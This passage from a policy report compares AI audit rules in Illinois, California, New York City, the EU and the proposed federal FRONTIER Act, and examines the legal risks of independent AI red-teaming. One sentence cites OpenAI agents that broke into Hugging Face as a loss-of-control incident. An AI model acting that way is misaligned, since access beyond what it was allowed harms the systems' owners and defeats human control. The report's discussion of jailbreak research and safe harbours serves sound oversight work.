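1. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time.
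2. Within 14 days, the company tells the verifier what it will do about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings with the verifier's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The government would receive the first report at the same time as the company, so the company could not soften it before officials read it. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge a redaction as too broad, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide whether the bill allowed the redaction. The company and the verifier would each keep the unredacted report and its supporting materials for at least five years.

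The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident. The bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model as such an incident, whether or not anyone is hurt, so it would probably have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. Companies that broke the auditing rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately.

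The bill's standard for judging safeguards is harder to apply than its rules on access. A verifier must decide whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. The verifier therefore has to compare benefits such as faster medical research with a small chance of mass death. Two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and a company could hire the one who expects larger benefits.

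An earlier draft would have applied this system to more companies. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the June version, which would have required all large frontier developers to hire licensed verifiers for audits twice a year.

### What would happen to state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning disclosure, incident reporting and outside audits of catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act as targets. AB 1405 might survive, because its duties fall mainly on auditors, but a court would probably have to decide.

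Illinois has prepared for a federal law differently. Its act lets a developer comply by following a federal standard that the state has designated, if the standard's audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. Companies would avoid a duplicate audit, and the state would keep its minimum audit requirements.

The federal bill could leave a gap between state and federal audits. Its ban on state requirements has no delayed start date, but companies would have a year to hire their first compliance auditors. If the bill became law in March 2028, Illinois's audit requirement might end immediately, and the federal audits that replace it might not begin until March 2029.

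In a September letter, about twenty advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked Senate leaders to require independent audits and not to weaken strong state laws (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act unchanged, its audit provisions would be better than Illinois's in most respects. The groups' concern about state law is still reasonable, because Congress could weaken the audit during negotiations but keep the ban, which would prevent states from filling the gap.

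### Arguments about compulsory audits

Supporters argue that outside audits make it harder for companies to overlook their own failures. TechEquity Action, a campaign group that backed AB 1405, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that automated systems with error rates above 90% had affected access to unemployment benefits and health insurance. It argued that independent audits might have caught the errors before people lost money. Oakland Privacy, which also supported the bill, said that businesses that have never commissioned an audit need somewhere to find a qualified auditor.

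The main objection is that AI auditing is not yet a mature profession. The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, opposed AB 1405, arguing that the field lacked comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and enough resources. The lack of conduct rules is an odd reason to oppose a law that creates them. The lack of standards is a stronger objection, since AB 1405 itself requires auditors to follow recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also notes that it is hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

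This objection applies much less to the Illinois audit than to the federal verifiers. An auditor needs a mature science of AI safety to judge whether a test was good enough, but not to establish that a company released a model without running a test it had promised. The states could therefore start with compliance audits now, while officials and researchers develop standards for the harder judgements.

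A coalition of industry groups including TechNet objected that existing law protected whistleblowers at audit firms and that another set of rules would confuse them. The rules do overlap, but an employee who reports an unregistered or biased auditor may find a specific rule easier to rely on than a general one.

Companies also worry about handing over sensitive data. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry criticism of the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing requirements. But CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed a plan to require third-party safety reviews. A company that already pays for security teams and outside evaluators has less to fear from such a rule than a smaller rival, so OpenAI's support is weak evidence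 that the burden would be light for everyone.

Some critics think the federal bill would act too late. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls it a meaningful step but argues that effective oversight also needs truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. The bill would require companies and verifiers to keep the materials behind an assessment, but it would not clearly require a developer to record every decision that a later verifier might want to examine.

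### Who would inspect the auditors

Companies that must be audited have a reason to look for an undemanding auditor. The Illinois act does little to prevent this. It creates no register or licence for auditors and assigns no official to review their work. The state can read the methods section of a redacted report and take the company to court, but it cannot bar an incompetent auditor from doing more audits.

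California's agency can investigate a registered auditor after receiving a complaint. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General, after giving the auditor a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. If the auditor is a licensed accountant, the state's Board of Accountancy investigates instead. These powers do not include routine inspections. The whistleblower protection is especially important because the company that benefited from a lenient audit and the auditor's own employees are the most likely to notice it.

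The federal bill would create the strongest supervision of verifiers. The Under Secretary would license them, examine their funding and revoke the licences of those who lost their independence or failed to follow their approved methods. A verifier could also lose its licence if a company it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out. This exception would give verifiers a strong reason to document the problems they find.

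The Under Secretary could order a further assessment to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. This power is the closest any of these laws comes to a federal board's inspections of the auditors of listed companies. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report each year on the verifiers' capacity and independence.

However, the bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's wilful misconduct had caused it. Without some protection, few organisations might accept the work, because one disaster could bankrupt them. But victims could not hold a verifier liable for carelessness, so deterring it would depend heavily on the Under Secretary's willingness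 to revoke licences.

### Access, evidence, redaction and publication compared

| Rule | What the auditor can see | Who keeps the evidence | Who redacts | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act, audits from 2028 | Materials reasonably necessary, under the company's security rules | The company keeps the report; nobody has to keep the working papers | The company | The company, within 30 days |
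| California AB 1405, from 2029 | Whatever the contract allows; the auditor must record the gaps | The auditor, for 10 years | No rule for audit reports | Nobody has to |
| California SB 813, criteria due by 2028 | Whatever the contract allows | No fixed period for audit evidence | The verifier, in its annual report on methods | Nobody has to publish findings about companies |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | No compulsory audit | No rule for audit evidence | The company, in its own documents | The company, for its own documents |
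| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Appropriate access to the model and information | The company keeps detailed descriptions of evaluations for 10 years | Depends on the contract | The evaluator, subject to confidentiality |
| FRONTIER Act compliance audit, proposed | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems | The company keeps the report; nobody has to keep the working papers | The company, but the Under Secretary gets the full text | The company, within 30 days |
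| FRONTIER Act licensed verifiers, proposed | The same, under narrower security rules | The company and the verifier, for 5 years | The company, but officials can challenge redactions | The company, within 30 days |

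## Results of compulsory audit publication in hiring and online platforms

Illinois will not require its first audit of an AI developer until 2028, so its publication rule has no results yet, but two older laws do. New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of hiring software since July 2023. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, and the first reports appeared in 2024. Few New York City employers have published an audit, and outsiders usually can't tell whether the others were required to. Most platforms publish their audit reports, but the auditors have left some of the most important questions unanswered.

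### The hiring tools that New York City covers

Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. Such a tool uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the final rule, which accompanies the statute in City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), a tool meets that test if the employer:

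- relies on the output alone;
- gives it more weight than any other criterion; or
- uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors.

Coverage therefore depends on how the employer uses the software. Suppose two companies buy the same scoring tool. The law covers the company that gives the score 60% of the weight and the interview 40%, but not the one that reverses those weights. Applicants have no way to tell which weights a company uses.

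An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor cannot have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and cannot work for the employer or the vendor during the audit or have a significant financial interest in either.

The employer must then post on the jobs section of its website the date of the audit, a summary of the results, an explanation of the data and the date it began using the tool. It must keep this information there for at least six months after it last uses the tool. The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The law does not require employers to send the audit to the city or to stop using a tool that turns out to be biased.

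### How to calculate an impact ratio

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In the city's own example, a tool passes 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 ÷ 51.7, or 0.84, just above the four-fifths (0.8) rule of thumb that US agencies use to identify possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

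The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Ratios for small groups are unstable. In the same example, the tool passes 7 of 17 Native American women, giving them a ratio of 0.79 relative to white men. One more pass would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as Native American women do here, but must explain why and still report the group's size and selection rate.

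If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can hide large differences among the best-scoring applicants. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, 50 of each score above the median, and the 20 highest scores all belong to men. The impact ratio is 1, which means the two groups have equal rates, but if the employer interviews only the top 20, no woman gets an interview.

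Local Law 144 does not require the audit to cover age. In the invented hiring example, the tool passed older applicants at half the rate of younger ones, an impact ratio of 0.5, but the retail chain could comply with the law without anyone calculating that ratio.

### What employers published

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether job seekers could find these audits. They randomly sampled 391 employers from a list of 511, mostly leading internship providers and companies that had hired recent Cornell University graduates. The list also included employers that the researchers already knew had published audits, which probably raised the final count.

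In October and November 2023, 155 trained students searched the employers' websites and their pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and did not submit applications. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask whether the study had missed anything. Twenty-six replied, which turned up two more audit reports.

The study found 18 audit reports (5% of employers) and 13 notices to applicants (3%). Eleven employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit report.

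These numbers do not mean that 95% of employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues give seven possible reasons for a missing report or notice:

1. The employer does not use a covered kind of tool.
2. It uses one but has never heard of the law.
3. It has decided that the law does not cover its tool.
4. It is still looking for an auditor.
5. It had an audit done but decided not to post the results.
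6. It sends the notice to applicants by email or post.
7. It posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

An employer in the first group complies fully and one in the fifth group breaks the law, but outsiders cannot tell them apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that have complied but not those that have failed to. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, an effect of the law that the published audits do not show.

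The published audits reported mostly favorable results, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool.

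Employers have a reason to hide a bad result, because a low ratio could help a rejected applicant or the EEOC build a discrimination case. The city can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. A year of daily fines could total about $547,500, more than iTutorGroup paid to settle its age discrimination case, but only if the city discovered the violation and charged the employer for every day.

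### Missing applicants and artificial data

A larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), collected every audit its researchers could find up to November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours and produced 116 audits in 44 reports. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. Some employers or auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared unless somebody had saved them.

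In 53% of these audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This figure is not directly comparable with the nine of 386 in the earlier study because the units differ. An audit with twenty ratios of at least 0.8 and one below it counts towards the 53%.

The more serious problem is missing information about applicants. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some of the people the tool had assessed, and several audits lacked this information for most of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Suppose a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x further applicants are of unknown race. If all of the unknown applicants belonged to that group, its true selection rate would be between these limits:

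s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

The city's example includes 250 applicants of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants would range from 26.6% (170 ÷ 640) if none of them were selected to 65.6% (420 ÷ 640) if all were. Dividing these rates by the white selection rate of 51.7% gives an impact ratio between 0.51 and 1.27, compared with the 0.84 reported in the audit.

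If the missing applicants all belonged to one group, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%. Even so, a reader often cannot tell from a good ratio whether the tool treats people equally.

The source of the data also limits what the audits can show. The rule allows auditors to use artificial test data when there are too few real cases, and 16% of the reports used it. Some of those auditors generated applicants' scores at random, so their results don't measure how the tool scores people. Auditors who used real data could combine records from several employers. Because employers often set different pass marks, the combined figures may not describe any one of them. Readers usually could not tell how much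 of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

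The department relied mainly on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff tested whether complaints got through. They called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells Local Law 144 audits.

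The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the data and methods, the auditors' independence and how employers had posted the results. The department had not consulted the city's technology office or used its own enforcement workbook for these checks.

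All 32 companies came from lists, compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published an audit. The 17 potential violations therefore occurred among employers that had at least tried to comply, and are not evidence about the much larger number that had published no audit.

The department responded that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak because most complaints fail to reach the department, so it would see little evidence either way. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, use the technology office's expertise and ask for demonstrations of the tools.

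However, the department declined to study why it received so few complaints, set up ways to find violations nobody had complained about, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department could do so.

WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since expanded the department's budget, staff and technical capabilities, and that it has a new research and analytics division. The new commissioner, Sam Levine, lists algorithmic decisions among his early priorities, alongside pricing, subscriptions and worker protection. His AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*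 (2026). The department can no longer cite a lack of staff so easily, but extra staff will do little about null compliance unless some of them investigate employers that have published nothing.

### Audits of online platforms in the European Union

The DSA's audit duty covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission formally designates each one, so it is clear who has to publish. Zornetta (2026) notes in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that platforms already reported figures about their own conduct, but that critics often doubted these were complete and called for verification.

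Article 37 of the DSA requires each provider to pay an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether it meets its duties under the law, such as handling reports of illegal content and assessing the risks its service creates for society. The provider must give the auditor access to all relevant data and its premises, and answer the auditor's questions.

The auditor's report describes what the auditor examined, the methods and the main findings, and gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the auditor could not examine something or reach an opinion, the report must explain why. If the opinion is not "positive", the auditor recommends specific measures and a timeframe. The provider then has one month to adopt an "audit implementation report" that sets out what it will do or justifies its refusal to follow a recommendation.

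Article 42 requires the provider to send the audit report and its own reply to the Commission and a national regulator. The provider must publish both, along with its risk assessment, within three months of receiving the audit report. It may publish versions without confidential information or anything that could make the service less secure, undermine public security or harm users. The Commission and the regulator still receive the complete text and the reasons for each removal, whereas officials in Illinois will first receive the redacted version.

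### What the platform audits found

The first reports were due by 28 November 2024. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 of the 19 overall opinions as negative, while KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) puts the share at 84%, or 16 of 19. Some auditors never state an overall opinion, so analysts have to infer it from the opinions on individual duties, which may explain the difference.

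KPMG compared the first two rounds:

| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms and search engines | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinions | 84% | 83% |
| Opinions on individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Opinions on individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Opinions on individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

A few failures can make an overall opinion negative, so the opinions on individual duties are more informative. The most common failure in 2025 concerned Article 16(5), which requires a platform to tell people promptly what it decided about content they reported and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave 43% of services a negative opinion on this duty. A regulator or consumer group could use that finding to decide which platforms to question.

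The improvement is harder to interpret because the second round included four new services, and the percentages for individual duties leave out cases where the auditor reached no conclusion. KPMG also found little evidence that platforms had permanently fixed their problems with notifying users. KPMG audits TikTok, so it has an interest in showing that audits lead to improvements.

Some comparisons between platforms are unreliable. Wikipedia had no negative opinions in 2024 but the highest share of negative opinions of any service in 2025. Its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the DSA, and KPMG counted that opinion once for every duty in the article, so a single negative opinion could count several times.

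The first-round services were due to publish their third set of reports at the end of November 2026, which is too recent for a similar comparison.

### Why auditors reached no conclusion

In 2025, auditors most often failed to reach a conclusion on Zalando, Facebook and Instagram, leaving 17% to 20% of the duties undecided. Zalando's auditor cited insufficient evidence. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram reached no conclusion mainly because the Commission was already investigating the platforms, and it gave no overall opinion on either platform. X was also under investigation, and its auditor responded with a negative overall opinion, although it had not given a negative opinion on any individual duty.

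The first round of audits had the same problem. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that Ernst & Young had skipped 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook and that KPMG had skipped six in its audit of TikTok. Ernst & Young argued that the Commission might have significant evidence that the auditors had not seen. It also said that Facebook had cooperated fully, so a lack of access was not the reason.

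Holznagel argues that nothing in Article 37 lets auditors skip auditing a duty because regulators are investigating it. The confidentiality provisions allow a platform to remove material from the public report, but they do not excuse the auditor from doing the work. FTI Consulting, which audited X, showed that this work was possible by examining X's risk assessments even though the Commission had opened proceedings over them. FTI reported that it had seen no evidence that X had carried out the assessments in a robust and effective way.

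An auditor could report its own evidence and mention that the European Commission is still investigating, though it risks embarrassment if the Commission later finds a violation that the audit missed. The Commission's rules describe these audits as a way to assess compliance early and inform supervision, which the audits cannot do if auditors wait for the Commission to finish investigating.

### How much the auditors tested

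Even when auditors reached a conclusion, they often judged the platform by its own standards. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content but does not define "frequently". Facebook's definition starts at seven violations in a year, which leads to a 24-hour block. Under its contract, Ernst & Young would not give opinions on legal interpretation, and Holznagel found no instance in which the firm said that one of Facebook's definitions was too weak. Auditors in Illinois could have the same difficulty with developers' own safety frameworks.

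Auditors also did little testing of their own. Holznagel found no sign of large-scale experiments, such as sending a platform many reports of illegal content to see how it responds. When auditors examined how a platform had assessed its risks, they mostly checked whether it had followed a procedure, not whether it had identified the right risks.

Recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see, received especially little scrutiny. At YouTube, Ernst & Young checked that the published list of main factors matched the documentation and code, but expressly gave no opinion on how the algorithms were designed, operated or monitored. The auditor had a legal right to the relevant data, so lack of access was probably not the obstacle.

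Holznagel's criticism is largely based on Ernst & Young's reports on two platforms, and others have judged the first round of audits more favorably. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments* calls the audits and risk assessments the most comprehensive and independent analysis of these platforms so far. The two views are compatible. Outsiders learned Facebook's definition of "frequently" from an audit report and can now object that seven violations is too many, even though the auditor did not.

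Comparing platforms remains difficult. KPMG found that some reports explained how the auditors had tested each duty and others did not. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* looked at how eight platforms let influencers label paid content and found that their audit reports documented compliance with this duty in very different ways.

### Enforcement of the platform audits

The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA, including its audit rules. In its January 2026 study, KPMG counted 58 requests for information and 15 investigations. Three of those investigations had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a €120 million fine against X in December 2025. The fine concerned X's paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not its audit.

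Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published an audit report by December 2025, but neither was necessarily late. The Commission designated them in May and July 2024, and a platform's duties begin four months after designation. If they had a year to complete the first audit and three months to publish it, as the first group did, Temu's report was due around the end of December 2025 and XNXX's in February 2026. Outsiders can work this out from public dates, but they cannot establish whether a New York employer owes a report.

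### The two laws compared

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Employers that use a covered tool | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Who decides whether the law applies | In practice, the employer | The Commission, which names them publicly |
| What the auditor checks | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | The platform's compliance with its DSA duties |
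| Auditor's discretion | Little over the formula, more over the data | Wide, including how to test and what vague duties mean |
| Comparability | The same ratio, from very different data | The same three opinions, based on different standards and tests |
| What officials receive | Nothing automatically | The full report and the reasons for any removals |
| Maximum penalty | $500 for a first violation, then $1,500 per violation, counted daily | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

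Publication fails mainly in New York, where it would be fairly easy to improve. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send their audits to the enforcement agency, which would post them all in one place and keep the old ones. This would save researchers most of the searching, but it would not reveal employers that had wrongly decided the law did not cover them. The city could require any employer that uses hiring software but claims not to be covered by the law to register that claim, much as the EU's AI Act does for providers who say their systems are not high-risk.

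Poor audit content is a problem under both laws, and better publication rules would not fix it. A complete public register in New York would still include audits based on random scores. The large platforms published hundreds of pages, but much of the text repeated the law's wording and the platform's own definitions. To improve the audits, legislators would have to specify which tests an auditor must run, when artificial data is acceptable, and that a regulator's investigation is no reason to leave a duty out of the audit.

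Enforcement is a separate weakness. The Comptroller's staff found the 17 potential violations by reviewing companies whose audits were already public. A register or stricter publication rules would not have exposed them sooner; the department needed to read the reports more carefully. The Commission receives the full text and can impose far larger fines, but in the second round auditors still left duties undecided because of its investigations. If the Commission keeps accepting such reports, auditors have little reason to change.

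## Researchers who test AI systems without permission

The firms that audit Facebook and TikTok have a legal right to the platforms' data, but the platforms pay them. Independent researchers have no client and no confidentiality agreement, so no company can veto their findings, and in the United States the First Amendment protects most truthful publication. But they have no general right to use the systems they test. To test a chatbot they usually need an account, and to open one they must accept terms of service that may forbid the test. A company that dislikes a finding can therefore object to how the researcher obtained it.

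### Terms of service and account suspensions

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited many common safety tests, including "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get a model past its restrictions. Companies write such terms to deter criminals, but researchers need to make some of the same requests, such as asking a chatbot for hate speech to test whether it will produce it.

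The artist Reid Southen, one of the paper's co-authors, helped show that Midjourney's image generator had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning, explanation or refund, which cost hundreds of dollars. It also banned credit cards and email addresses, which made new accounts hard to open. Midjourney warned in its terms that if someone's knowing infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

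Longpre and colleagues also knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection during public-interest research, but withheld most details to protect the researchers. They describe people choosing safer topics, sharing results only with close contacts, or waiting to see what happens to others. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who already do such work, so it omits anyone who gave up before starting.

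Researchers can avoid suspension by testing models they can download and run themselves, which partly explains why so many studies use Meta's Llama. But those studies cannot show how a closed product such as ChatGPT behaves. US companies can generally choose their customers, and none of the leading cases below gives a researcher the right to keep an account.

### When breaking the terms might be a crime

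The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and also allows companies to sue. If a breach of the terms of service counted as unauthorised access, companies could in effect use their terms to decide what is a crime.

Two rulings have greatly reduced that danger. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, researchers wanted to create fictitious job seekers and job advertisements on hiring websites to learn whether the sites' algorithms discriminated by race or sex, but the sites' terms banned false information. In March 2020 a federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled that violating a consumer website's terms is not in itself a crime under the CFAA. The judge dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the First Amendment protected the research. An auditor who sent the hiring vendor fake applications that differed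 only in graduation year would be doing something very similar. However, other courts do not have to follow a district court's ruling.

The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had accepted money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use, but not for that purpose. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the law covers people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, not people who misuse information they are allowed to obtain. The Court did not decide whether a contract can close off part of a computer or only a technical barrier, such as a password, can.

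In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop private lawsuits, and it concerns security flaws, so a test for racial bias may fall outside it. In the same year the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied *Van Buren* to hiQ, a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles. The court held that collecting data from pages open to everyone probably does not violate the CFAA.

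These rulings are harder to apply to chatbots because most chatbots require a login. A researcher with a valid account who types a jailbreak can argue that they used only the part of the system the company had opened to them, but none of these rulings settles the point. Opening a new account after a ban is riskier, because in 2016 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the company Power Ventures had broken the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

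### Contract claims

A researcher can break a contract without committing a crime. After winning against LinkedIn on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), hiQ lost on the claim that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and in December 2022 it accepted a $500,000 judgment.

*X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* tested whether a company could use such claims against its critics. The Center, a campaign group, had published reports about hate speech on X, based partly on posts it had collected with automated software. X's terms forbid this practice, known as scraping. X sued in 2023, seeking tens of millions of dollars for advertising it said it had lost.

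In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the case and wrote that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". X had not sued for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false. The judge held that X could not use a contract claim to recover losses from advertisers' reactions to the reports. The CFAA claim failed because X had not shown the kind of technological harm the law covers, such as damage to its systems. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and researchers should check the outcome before relying on the ruling.

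The decision protects publication better than it protects testing. A company that could prove direct costs, such as those from overloaded servers, would have a stronger claim. The judge also relied partly on a California law against lawsuits that suppress public debate, and not every state has such a law. A lawsuit can deter people even if it fails. Longpre and colleagues cite a November 2023 news report, published while the case was still running, in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X because they feared Elon Musk might sue them.

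AI developers have made similar accusations. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI argued that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to obtain its evidence.

### Copyright law and the 2024 decision

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans people from bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software, even if they copy nothing. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office, and one covers good-faith security research.

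In October 2024, the Librarian refused a 2023 petition for a further exemption meant to let researchers investigate bias in generative AI. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from terms of service and account restrictions, which an exemption from section 1201 would not remove.

That reasoning is sound, so much ordinary prompting probably does not break section 1201. But a researcher who has to get past a real access control to study bias still faces legal risk, because the security exemption may not cover the work. The exemptions granted in 2024 last until October 2027, when the next round should end.

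### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies make two voluntary promises. One is a legal safe harbour, in which a company would agree not to sue or threaten anyone who researches its systems in good faith. It would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, bring no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms of service that prohibited the work. If somebody else sued, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

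The protection would depend on conduct, so a freelance journalist could qualify as easily as a professor. Researchers would have to:

- test only the systems the policy covers;
- report any vulnerability promptly;
- keep its details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and for longer if publishing them would break the law;
- avoid disrupting the service, destroying data or harming other users;
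- stop if they come across other people's data, report it at once and delete their copies.

The company could delay publication of the details but not prevent it indefinitely. The rule on deleting personal data protects privacy but makes it harder to keep evidence. A researcher who found that a chatbot revealed strangers' medical records would need to note the prompt, the time and the type of information before deleting the records.

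Someone other than the company also has to decide what counts as good faith. In early 2024, Anthropic and Meta offered safe harbours for security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question, so researchers could not know in advance whether they would be protected.

Under the second promise, a technical safe harbour, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research and would reinstate any it had wrongly suspended. Universities, public bodies or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, issue their access keys and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's user data. A company unwilling to let outsiders do this could instead offer an appeals process with published criteria and, ideally, independent reviewers.

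A company can waive only its own claims. If a researcher makes an image generator produce sexual images of children, possessing them may be illegal, whatever the developer has promised. Protection from criminal law would have to come from legislators or prosecutors.

### How to report a flaw

A safe harbour is of limited use if researchers don't know where to report their findings. In March 2025 Longpre and a larger group published a second proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They called for standard flaw reports, company programmes that accept reports of every kind of flaw and protect the people who submit them, and a way to pass reports to every affected company. Their definition of a flaw includes discriminatory output as well as security holes.

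Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, turned much of this into a working online form, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Suppose a researcher discovers that a language model behind several hiring tools marks down applicants with early graduation years. The report would proceed as follows:

1. The researcher answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
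2. The form asks only the questions relevant to those answers. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can fill up to 30.
3. FLARE-AI produces a report that both people and computers can read. The researcher can download it without giving a name or leaving a copy on the server.
4. The form suggests recipients, such as the model's developer, security agencies and public incident databases, and sends the report to those the researcher selects.

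If the person answers yes to the question about child abuse material, the form stops and directs them to the proper authorities, because sending the evidence could itself be a crime.

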